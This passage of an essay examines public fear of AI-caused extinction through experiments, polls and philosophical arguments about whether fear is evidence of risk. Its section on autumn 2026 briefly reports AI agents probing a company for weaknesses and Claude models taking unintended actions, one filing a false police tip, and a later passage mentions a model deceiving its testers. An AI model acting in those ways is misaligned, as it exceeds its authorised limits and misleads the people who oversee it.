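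Some evidence goes against the idea that useful products calm people about extinction. In an earlier YouGov poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Frequent users may read more about AI, so the poll does not show that using it raises concern. But if a helpful chatbot were very reassuring, we would expect frequent users to be less concerned than people who never use AI.

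### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments on these warnings. Critics often say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does, such as spreading misinformation or reproducing social biases. Hoes and Gilardi, both political scientists, tested this claim in three online studies in 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons.

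Three groups of participants each read five headlines, with a few lines of text under each. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the style would be the same for all three groups.

In the first study, people who had read about extinction rated AI's capability to cause existential harm 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale than the control group did. That is as if 28 in every 100 people had moved up one point and the rest had not changed their ratings. The third study found a similar difference of 0.25 points. When the researchers asked the same question on a ten-point scale, the difference was 0.31 points, which is proportionally smaller, and it was not statistically significant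 after they corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

A few headlines can slightly change people's judgment of the risk. The experiments may understate the overall effect of warnings, because by 2024 many participants had probably already come across the idea of an AI catastrophe. The studies could measure only the added effect of five more headlines.

The extinction warnings did not consistently distract people from AI's immediate harms. In the first study, the extinction headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm, by 0.18 points. In the second, they seemed to lower the rated impact of immediate harm by 0.42 points out of ten, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction and did not recur in the larger third study. As with climate change and COVID-19, there is little sign that worry about one danger reduces worry about another.

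Participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. More surprisingly, they rated the impact of the two about equally, although they were asked to imagine that each had happened. Taken literally, these ratings mean that a threat to humanity's existence would matter about as much as biased software. Participants may have been unable to feel how much worse the existential harms would be, as research on large death tolls suggests. Or the ten-point scale may have been too narrow, since someone who gives misinformation an 8 can rate human extinction only two points higher.

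Hoes and Gilardi measured judgments of capability, likelihood and impact, not fear. Their second study included a question about feelings toward AI, but their article concentrates on the judgments. The University of Zurich nevertheless wrote, in a caption in its announcement of the research, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that people fear for their jobs more than for their survival.

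### A frightening article and a hopeful one

One experiment did ask people what they felt. Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, described it in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk. The study randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that AI is advancing rapidly and could lead to a catastrophe because people misuse it or because it gets out of control. One covered only the risks, another emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the third began with the risks and ended with the promising efforts.

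All the participants then rated the existential risk from AI from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The frightening article raised these ratings the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Each group had about 300 people, and 9% of those who read the frightening article chose the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. Readers of the frightening article were also a third as likely as the control group to choose the lowest rating.

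Readers reported the emotions they felt while reading. According to Johanna's analysis, the frightening article raised risk ratings mainly by making readers afraid. The effect would have been larger if readers had not found this article less credible than the others.

This is the most direct evidence that a written warning about AI can frighten people before any catastrophe has happened. However, it doesn't show that fear made people rate the risk as higher, because the experiment randomly assigned only the articles. Someone persuaded by the arguments may have rated the risk as high and reported fear as a result. A reader of the post also pointed out that there was only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. Johanna asks readers to interpret the results with caution because the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

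The frightening article did most to raise participants' support for a six-month pause in some AI development, and people who felt more fear were more likely to support a pause. All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support for the agency was highest among readers of the hopeful article, who were more inclined to think that regulation would work. This resembles the finding that fear appeals are more effective when people are told that the recommended action works. But the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant, so the study does not show that hope raises support for regulation more than fear does.

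### One victim, or everyone

A warning of extinction can describe only an imaginary victim. Ward and colleagues, in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, tested whether describing an individual victim makes people worry more about the risks of AI. They gave each of 1,794 people from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia a short story about a risk such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots, biased facial recognition or the design of chemical weapons. For each risk, one version described a single victim and the other gave statistics about the size of the problem.

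Concern rose after people read any of the stories, and was slightly higher afterward among those who had read about one victim. The difference was statistically significant but only 0.06 points on the concern scale. It disappeared when the researchers controlled for how vivid people found the stories, which suggests that vividness explained it. Such a small effect fits the larger body of research on identified victims, in which the average effect on giving is near zero.

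The most compelling story Ward and colleagues tested, about someone poisoned by a nerve agent that AI had designed, was the only one not taken from a news report. People can evidently respond strongly to an invented harm, so a warning can be effective before a real disaster happens. But readers already know what poison does to a body. In a story where AI takes control of the world, they would have to imagine the cause as well as the harm, and the study did not test such a story.

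Trippenbach and colleagues compared warnings of extinction with other messages about AI. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages, chosen at random from the 18, and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

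Jobs was the top theme and children also did well, while existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups. Its highest rank was fourth, among people aged 18 to 24.

A ranking of this kind shows which messages people prefer, but not how much effect any of them has. Because respondents have to pick a least compelling message in each set, one theme must come last even if all six would move people to act. The ranking also doesn't measure fear. A person might find a warning of extinction terrifying and still think a message about jobs gives her a better reason to call her representative.

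Three messages are also a small sample for each theme. One unpopular message about a chatbot used as a therapist pulled down the average for mental health, and without it, the theme would have scored in the middle. The wording of the extinction messages may have lowered their scores in a similar way.

One of the researchers, Trippenbach, works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI risk, and the paper recommends doing so by talking about jobs and children instead of extinction. Its own focus groups provide some evidence against the advice about jobs. Participants cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the danger with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

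### A book talk at Harvard

These messages were all short. A longer argument might persuade more people, and a survey at Harvard gives some idea of the effect. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for about another 13.

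*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

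That makes the change look larger than it was. If every answer counts as the midpoint of its range, the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| How much people had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
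|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

It makes sense that newcomers changed their minds most, since the others had already heard the arguments. But people reported their earlier knowledge only after the event, and an hour with Soares may have led some to decide they had known less than they thought. The drop among experts comes from two people.

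The audience was also far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of voters who agreed with the same sentence in a 2023 national poll. The audience's initial median estimate was about 50%, compared with 5% in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, although those researchers were not asked to assume unimpeded development. The Harvard event had no comparison group, and Soares helped to evaluate his own talk. Some people may have raised their estimates because they thought they were expected to, though the survey was anonymous.

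Kestin and Soares asked people how likely they thought a catastrophe was and how confident they were, but not how they felt. Someone who leaves a lecture thinking that humanity has a 70% chance of losing everything may be terrified or may feel little fear.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

*AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter for September 2026, described a surge of public attention to AI risk. It reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Coxon also said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The newsletter also reported the views of Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which works on making AI systems behave as people intend. Hubinger personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at above 10%, but judged that current models posed little risk.

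The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all called for slower development of advanced AI.

Real incidents occurred at the same time, many involving *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The Pakistani newspaper also carried a report that rogue OpenAI agents had probed Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for weaknesses two months before a major hack. In October Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. According to Fortune, one had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

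This combination should have frightened people more than the warnings of 2023 did. They could see that insiders were alarmed and that one had quit. The incidents also gave them something to picture. A false tip to the police is far less serious than extinction, but it is a real example of an AI system doing something its makers did not intend.

### What the polls recorded

Polls found widespread concern about AI. In a Public First survey of 2,064 American adults for Politico on September 13–15, 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant, and 26% called it moderate, according to the Express Tribune. On September 18, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In Britain, YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after a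 week of warnings about AI catastrophe.

At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. 30% said American AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47% said the companies should slow down.

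Several pollsters have asked the same question at different times, which makes it possible to see whether concern about AI has grown. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans for several years whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. YouGov has also asked people to choose words to describe how they feel about advances in AI, first in March 2025 (YouGov, 2025) and again about a year later (YouGov, 2026).

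| Share of Americans who | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Are concerned about AI ending humanity: liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% (2026) |
| Are concerned about AI ending humanity: conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% (2026) |
| Are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% (December 2022) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Feel "concerned" about advances in AI | 47% (March 2025) | 47% (March–April 2026) |
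| Feel "cautious" about advances in AI | 54% (March 2025) | 54% (March–April 2026) |

Almost all of the rise in the Pew series happened in the first half of 2023. The share who were more concerned than excited about AI went from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following summer, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% ever since. During those months ChatGPT was spreading and the first prominent warnings of extinction appeared, so either could have caused the rise. Unlike public panics, which collapse, the concern has lasted for three years.

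In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. If the warnings had made people feel worse about AI in general, the affect heuristic predicts that they would also have thought less of its everyday benefits, but apparently they did not. People may be able to worry about extinction without changing their view of the chatbots they use, just as participants in the German survey rated different uses of AI very differently.

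### Why only liberals?

The rise in concern among liberals is the clearest change in the table, and it is hard to explain by fear alone. Liberals and conservatives could read the same warnings and hear about the same incidents. If these had frightened people directly, concern should have risen among conservatives too, but it did not.

Politics may explain this. President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk and treats AI development as a priority, which gives his supporters a reason to discount the danger and his opponents a reason to take it seriously. Something similar happened with climate change. But some people may have changed how they describe themselves since 2023, which would change the figures even if nobody became more or less worried.

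The size of the partisan gap depends on the question. In the Politico poll, 70% of 2024 Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. A few days later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

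The split may also be recent. Travis M.'s *What concerns people about AI?* reports an October 2025 survey of 403 Americans that covered 16 possible problems with AI, from misinformation to superintelligence. Political views did not predict how concerned people were overall. But the sample was small, and only a few of the 16 problems involved catastrophe, so the split over extinction could already have existed.

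### Did the concern last?

By early October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll described by Bull (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. People can hold that view because they worry about jobs or deepfakes, so we cannot infer from this figure whether concern about extinction remained as high as in September.

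In mid-November, Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five high-quality surveys. The surveys asked about AI in different ways, but all found that more Americans viewed it negatively than positively. Many people choose a middle answer if there is one. In the Pew survey, 37% did, and only 9% gave the positive answer. The Pew figures date from June, before Coxon resigned. They show that Americans' unfavorable view of AI did not begin with the events of September, but not whether opinion changed afterward.

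A proper test would be to ask the Quinnipiac or Politico question again some months later. If concern had fallen sharply by then, the concern in September would look like a panic that depends on a run of news stories. If it had stayed high, the change in opinion would look more like the shift of 2023.

### Warnings or events?

Even a lasting rise would not show that warnings had caused it, because the public heard about the resignation, the executives' appeals and the rogue agents within a few weeks. Quinnipiac introduced its results as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", which covers both a warning and the incidents that prompted it. People could have responded to the news that an AI system had escaped its makers' control even if no expert had mentioned extinction.

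The effect of a warning also depends on who gives it. In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity are sincere, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in those leaders. People who think a warning is marketing have no reason to be frightened by it. Coxon may have been easier to believe after leaving the industry, but no poll has separated the effect of that resignation from that of the executives' statements.

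People who had heard about Coxon probably follow AI news more closely than people who had not, and may have been more concerned to begin with, so comparing the two groups might not isolate the warning's effect. It would be better to survey the same people before and after the warning, or to show some people Coxon's warning and others a report about a rogue agent. Hoes and Gilardi came closest to the second approach in their experiments, and found that headlines alone have a modest effect.

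### Concerned, or afraid?

The Politico poll measured how great people thought the risk was. Two days after it came out, Landymore (2026) reported its results in the technology magazine Futurism under the title *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. But people can call a risk significant and stay calm, as many householders do with radon.

Questions about concern are only slightly better. YouGov has asked people how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will end the human race. Someone who thinks this would be appalling but is almost sure it will not happen could honestly answer "very concerned" because of the outcome or "not at all concerned" because of the odds, so the answer would not show what the person feels.

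Small changes in wording can also have a large effect on poll results. In early 2026, 41% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race, and 14% were very concerned. In September, 73% told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI could "potentially threaten" human survival, and 38% were very concerned. AI is a technology, so anyone concerned about it ending the human race should have told YouGov they were concerned too. Events between the polls may explain some of the difference, but it is also much easier to be concerned about a potential threat than about the end of the human race.

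YouGov's list of feelings is closer to a measure of emotion. In the spring of 2026, when people could choose as many words as they liked, 54% of Americans said they felt cautious about advances in AI, 47% concerned and 23% scared. Homeowners who had found radon also gave higher ratings for concern than for fright. The answers to YouGov's question don't show what scared people, which could have been unemployment or surveillance as easily as extinction. The poll was taken months before Coxon's resignation, so YouGov would need to repeat the question to show whether the autumn frightened more people.

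People also expect AI to harm society more than it harms them. In the same survey, 46% expected it to affect society negatively, but only 28% expected it to affect their own lives negatively. Travis M. found that 55% of participants were highly concerned about what AI would do to society, and 35% about what it would do to their own lives. Americans answer questions about climate change similarly. The distinction makes no sense for extinction, which would kill everyone alive at the time. Someone who is concerned for humanity but not for herself is probably not picturing her own death, and so feels little fear.

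Answers about jobs show the same gap. In the YouGov survey, 64% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in the United States, but only 14% of employed people were very concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay to it. In September, 38% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were very concerned about human survival. It seems likelier that when people say this, they mean that human survival is an important subject, though perhaps more people really are anxious about the species than about their own jobs or pay.

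### What people do about it

People who feared extinction would presumably want politicians to act. In May and June 2026, the magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters about AI. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters surveyed, left AI off their list.

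These voters may still care about AI. They could name only two issues, and somebody who cannot pay the rent may put prices first whatever she thinks about AI. Others may doubt that any politician could prevent extinction. Even so, it is unlikely that most of them felt the dread that people feel about a danger they expect to kill them. Many may have chosen "likely" without thinking about what it would mean. Coleman and colleagues found a similar mismatch for extinction from any cause.

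Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll together, think the danger will remain theoretical to people until they see effects in their own lives. Yank-Jacobs worries that it may take a crisis to change this. They point out that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are the most exposed to AI. But most voters work in neither, so they must have learned about the exposure from other people or from the news. That suggests descriptions of harm can sometimes affect people as experience does, if the harm has happened to somebody.

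Climate change is a similar case of people expecting doom without acting on it. A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, mentioned a survey in which more than half of young people thought climate change had doomed humanity. The commenter added that support for European Green parties had not surged.

Internet searches are another sign of what is on people's minds, and unlike poll answers, they are unprompted. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the *Statement on AI Risk* and other prominent warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose after news stories about young people who had killed themselves following conversations with chatbots. These were identifiable people with grieving parents. The data end in 2025, before Coxon's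 warning, so they don't cover any response to it. Searches for these terms may also miss frightened people who use different words or avoid the subject.

In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll reported that Americans were using AI more even as their views of it soured. Their growing use is poor evidence that they are unafraid. Someone afraid of flying can protect himself by staying off planes, but giving up chatbots makes no one safer from extinction. Fear of AI catastrophe would have to show in other behavior, such as giving money to a campaign, calling a representative, or at least talking about it. In Johanna's experiment, people who read either the frightening or the hopeful article were more likely than the control group to say that they would look for more information about the risks and talk about them over the next six months. The effects were small, and the study did not check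 whether anyone did so.

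## What fear, or its absence, shows about the size of a risk

People who think AI is safe can point out that most people show no sign of dread in their daily lives, while those who think it is dangerous can cite polls in which most people say they are concerned. Research on risk perception offers a reply to both, by explaining these reactions through causes that would produce them whether or not the danger was real. Philosophers call such replies *debunking arguments*.

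The reply to people who take comfort from public calm is:

1. People feel little fear of statistical hazards, even serious ones.
2. AI catastrophe is a statistical hazard.
3. People would therefore feel little fear of it even if it were likely.
4. So public calm is no evidence that AI is safe.

The reply to people who cite public alarm has the same form:

1. People greatly fear hazards that seem new, uncontrollable and able to kill many at once, even when the harm is very unlikely.
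2. AI catastrophe seems to have these features.
3. People would therefore be alarmed about it even if it were very unlikely.
4. So public alarm is no evidence that AI is dangerous.

Radon is fairly good evidence that hazards known only through statistics arouse little fear. Nuclear power supports the claim about alarm, though the survey evidence leaves it doubtful whether newness belongs on the list.

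In both arguments, the third premise is much stronger than the first. The first is that people fear some serious hazards too little, whereas the third is that they would fear AI no more if catastrophe were likely than if it were not.

### What the arguments take away

Public calm is evidence of safety only if people are more likely to be calm when AI is safe than when it is dangerous. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how much difference it makes:

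odds of danger after seeing calm = odds before × (chance of calm if AI is dangerous ÷ chance of calm if AI is safe)

Suppose a woman has studied the technical arguments and puts the chance that AI is dangerous at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that the public is either calm or alarmed. The table shows what she should conclude from each reaction, using invented values for how closely public feeling follows the danger.

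| How closely feeling follows danger | Chance of calm if dangerous | Chance of calm if safe | Her estimate if the public is calm | Her estimate if the public is alarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 80% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Weakly | 60% | 80% | 7.7% | 18.2% |
| Strongly | 20% | 80% | 2.7% | 30.8% |

If the debunking arguments are entirely right, the top row applies and she stays at 10%, a figure that came from the technical arguments alone. If she had treated public calm as strong evidence and gone down to 2.7%, she should now go back up to 10%. She would only be correcting a mistake, even if it may look as though a fact about human psychology had shown AI to be more dangerous. If the technical arguments had supported 0.1%, she would have gone back to 0.1%.

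If public calm is equally likely whether or not AI is dangerous, then so is public alarm, and neither is evidence about the risk. A campaigner who dismisses calm as a failure of imagination therefore cannot consistently cite alarm as a sign that people have sensed the danger, and a skeptic who attributes alarm to science fiction cannot treat calm as a sign of safety.

Neither argument applies to people's reasons. An engineer who is frightened because a model deceived its testers may feel the same fear as someone who has watched a film about robots, but the test result is evidence whatever she feels. The public's concern presumably comes partly from hearing about such results. To that extent, counting it in addition to what the engineers know would count the same evidence twice.

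### A theory that can explain anything

The same research can explain both calm and alarm, which should make us suspicious. A psychologist can say that people in a poll are calm because the hazard is abstract, or alarmed because it is dreadful, depending on what the poll finds.

A blog post from the Cultural Cognition Project, a research group at Yale Law School, describes a climate skeptic who picked psychological mechanisms to explain to other skeptics why so many Americans think global warming is dangerous, just as people worried about the climate pick them to explain why the public is calm. The law professor Dan Kahan, in *Making Climate-Science Communication Evidence-based*, argues that researchers cannot find the cause of a public conflict by looking through a list of known mechanisms, because many of them could plausibly be responsible and only tests can show which ones are.

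A theory can explain opposite results and still make predictions. The theory of buoyancy explains why wood floats and iron sinks, and it predicts what other materials will do from their density. A theory of fear would likewise have to state beforehand what determines whether a hazard frightens people. One candidate is whether they can picture both the harm and how the hazard would cause it. Researchers would need to measure this separately from fear. Otherwise, they could always conclude afterward that a frightening hazard must have been easy to picture.

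They would also have to choose which response they are predicting. People may rate AI catastrophe as dreadful while feeling little fear, but that is a prediction only if someone says in advance which measure will be high and which will be low. Because many polls on AI have already been published, a fair test would need new events or a hazard that pollsters have not yet asked about.

Researchers could use YouGov's list of feelings to test the idea that people fear a hazard only if they can picture the harm. They might predict that the share of Americans who choose "scared" will rise by at least ten points after an AI system kills people on camera, but by less than three after another prominent researcher resigns with a warning. If the resignation raised the share by ten points, they would have to give up the idea. Even if the idea passed this test, it would predict only how people react to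 AI, not what AI will do.

### Carlsmith's argument for worrying now

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that he had taken the arguments about AI seriously for years without feeling them. When he thought of nuclear war, he pictured flames and charred cities, but when he thought of AI, he could only come up with "nano-bots". Someone he asked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center in Oxford, suggested "whirling knives".

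Carlsmith became more worried when he tried the new language models, although he had expected them to improve quickly. He thinks this was probably a mistake, because if he could foresee that such models would arrive and worry him, he should have been more worried beforehand.

The argument depends on a rule about probabilities. A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, each weighted by how likely she is to hold it:

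probability today = p₁P₁ + p₂P₂ + …

Here each P is a probability she might come to hold, and p is the chance that she will. Suppose she thinks that, once she has seen advanced AI up close, there is a 50% chance that she will put the risk of catastrophe at 40%, and a 50% chance that she will put it at 5%. Then she should already put it at

0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%

If she says 5% today, she is ignoring half of what she expects to learn.

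Carlsmith illustrates the cost of breaking the rule with a bet about GPT-6, then a future model. A man thinks that if GPT-6 proves to be "scary smart", the chance of catastrophe will be 20%. He therefore agrees that, in that case, he will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 if catastrophe happens. By his present estimate the ticket will be worth $20, so this looks like a good deal. But when he sees the model he is shaken, raises his estimate to 50%, and has to sell for $30 a ticket that he now values at $50. (The example ignores the difficulty of collecting the winnings.)

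People can follow the rule and still expect to become more worried. In an example Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill her, so she puts her risk of death at 8%. After a mile she will see a sign if there is no waterfall. She will probably see no sign, in which case her estimate will rise to 10%. This small increase is predictable, but it is balanced by the 20% chance that her estimate will drop to zero.

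The rule also limits how far a person can expect her estimate to rise:

chance of ever reaching probability x ≤ probability today ÷ x

Someone who puts the risk at 1% today can therefore give at most a 2% chance that her estimate will ever reach 50%. If she gave it a 3% chance, those futures alone would contribute 1.5% to the average, which is more than 1%, and no other future can contribute less than zero. She can also give at most a 50% chance that her estimate will ever reach 2%, and at most a 10% chance that it will ever reach 10%. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe can give at most a 1% chance that her estimate will ever fall to 99%.

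Carlsmith found that he had probably broken the rule himself. In 2021 he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these figures imply that he would put the risk at about 8% once such systems existed. He realized he would be much more worried than that if he faced machines that could outdo people at science, strategy and persuasion, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

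### Should later fear count?

The rule concerns beliefs, and fear is not a belief. In the shock experiments, people became more afraid as the moment approached, though they had no new reason to think the shock more likely. A woman who expects to become terrified of advanced AI, but not to think catastrophe more likely, has no reason to change her estimate. Someone who raises her estimate to 22.5% has satisfied the rule even if she feels calm. Carlsmith's argument therefore works only for people who expect their later fear to come with a higher estimate, and who think that estimate will be more accurate.

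Later estimates can also be wrong. Carlsmith gives the example of a person with a phobia of flying, who knows that he will think a crash much more likely once he is on the plane. He should not raise his estimate today, because he has good reason to distrust the later one. The same correction can apply to AI. Suppose the woman at 22.5% decides that in half of the futures in which she says 40%, she has panicked and the right estimate would be 5%. Her probability today should then be 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 5%, or 13.75%.

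Carlsmith mostly trusts his later self, who will have seen more. He compares a journalist, who may have the accurate casualty count, with a soldier, who knows what a casualty means. But this comparison suggests that seeing a danger up close teaches people how bad it is, not how likely it is. After meeting a very capable AI system, a person might learn that a catastrophe would be even worse than she had imagined, but have no reason to change her estimate of how likely it is.

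Being close to a danger can also make people too calm. Carlsmith notes that people get used to new technology quickly, and may decide that an AI system cannot be the frightening thing they had imagined because their daily lives still feel ordinary. He still thinks that if he later becomes less afraid, that should count as evidence too, because otherwise he would be accepting only the changes of mind that made him more worried.

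A lack of fear might also mean that the argument for danger is weak. Experienced people often sense that something is wrong with an argument before they can say what. Carlsmith used to give more weight to the possibility that his lack of fear reflected a weak argument, and he still thinks that people who do not feel what they claim to believe should ask why. But a lack of fear is evidence of a weak argument only if a strong one would have caused fear, and strong arguments about statistical hazards often do not. Carlsmith gives death as an example. Everybody knows they will die, but many people feel it only when a doctor shows them a scan.

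Another philosopher, Kevin Dorst, has challenged the rule itself. In his example, a man with no political opinions gives a 50% chance that two political claims are either both true or both false. He knows he will soon become either a Republican, who believes both, or a Democrat, who believes neither. Either way that probability will rise, so he can predict a change that the rule forbids. Dorst argues that this can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it is hard to know how to interpret it. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* disputes this. Much of the evidence about AI is ambiguous, so if Dorst is right, a person might reasonably expect to become more worried without being more worried today.

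The rule is also less useful for people who have never formed a careful estimate. Carlsmith imagines someone being pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato. She says one in 10⁵⁰, and a moment later one in 10⁴⁰. By the rule, she should have given such a change less than a one-in-a-billion chance, but she only made up two tiny numbers. Carlsmith adds that people who realize their old estimate was far too low should correct it, rather than keep the new one low to look consistent.

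### The cost of feeling it

People who accept Carlsmith's argument might try to make themselves feel the danger. In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a student named Nathan says he became depressed when he began to feel what he already believed about AI. He lost much of his motivation to work and to help others, put off his exams and thought less clearly. He also examined his beliefs about AI more closely and thinks his views on AI safety improved somewhat, but he judged this benefit too small to justify the harm.

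Nathan warns that his experience may not be typical. He had a history of obsessive rumination, and at the time he had other difficulties and had begun to feel the certainty of his own death. He had always been good at acting on beliefs he did not feel, so he had little to gain from feeling this one. He advises some people not to try to feel the risk, but he does not advise anyone to lower their estimate of it. Carlsmith replied that what to believe and how to live with the belief are separate questions, and that both matter. The rule supports Nathan's advice, because a person can raise her estimate of the risk and act on it without frightening herself.

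### Does emotion distort judgment or express values?

So far, fear has counted as evidence only if it helps people estimate how likely a harm is. Some scholars think this misunderstands what emotions do. The dispute began with Cass Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear* (2005). According to the Cultural Cognition Project (2016), Sunstein blamed public conflict over risk on quick, intuitive thinking and wanted to give more power to expert agencies protected from political pressure.

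Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) replied in *Fear of Democracy* that people's fears reflect their cultural values. Sunstein (2006) answered in *Misfearing* that these cultural differences themselves result from people's limited ability to reason. He uses "misfearing" both for fear without significant danger and for neglect of serious risks. Kahan and Slovic (2006) argued in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that a democracy cannot simply dismiss its citizens' perceptions on those grounds. Yet Sunstein's side relies heavily on research on affect by Slovic himself and others.

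In *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* (2008), Kahan argues that most of the evidence fits both views. After a school shooting, for example, people with egalitarian values picture the dead children and see more danger in guns. People with individualist values think of the staff, who could not legally bring guns to school, and see more danger in gun control. Sunstein would say that a vivid event has distorted their judgment, while Kahan says that emotion has helped each group find the position that expresses its values. In one survey he cites, 87% of people who opposed more gun control said it would be wrong to ban law-abiding citizens from owning guns for self-protection, even if gun control greatly reduced crime.

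Kahan, Slovic and three coworkers tested two views of how emotion affects judgments of risk. If emotion substitutes for information, it should influence people less when they know more. If it helps people relate a hazard to their values, it should influence them more when they know more, because they need to know something about the hazard first. The researchers asked people about nanotechnology. About 80% had heard little or nothing about it, but almost 90% had an opinion. Feelings about nanotechnology predicted judgments of its risks and benefits more strongly among people who already knew something about it, and among people to whom the researchers had given information.

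This result counts against the idea that people use feeling only when they lack facts, but the affect heuristic can also explain it. Someone who has barely heard of nanotechnology has few images of it to attach feelings to, and reading about it may supply some. Kahan himself says the study does not settle the matter.

If Kahan is right, people's fears reveal more about their values than about the hazard. The rise in concern about extinction among American liberals but not conservatives could be an example. But a belief about danger can express a person's values and still be false, and Kahan accepts that people of every outlook have an interest in being protected from real catastrophes. He recommends presenting sound information in ways that do not threaten any group's values. For instance, he reports that proposals to use nuclear power against global warming made hierarchical and individualist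 people more open to evidence that warming is serious.

The philosopher Sabine Roeser, in *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk* (2012), separates the size of a risk from whether it is acceptable. Experts usually measure a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability. Roeser argues that this leaves out whether the people exposed to the risk agreed to it and whether they also get the benefits, and that emotions such as sympathy and indignation make people notice these things. Fear is a harder case for Roeser, because it can point to a real threat but can also rest on a factual mistake, as fear of flying does. Roeser wants factual information to correct mistaken fears. *Ethical intuitions about risks* likewise calls intuition a bad guide to the quantitative side of risk, a view Sunstein shares.

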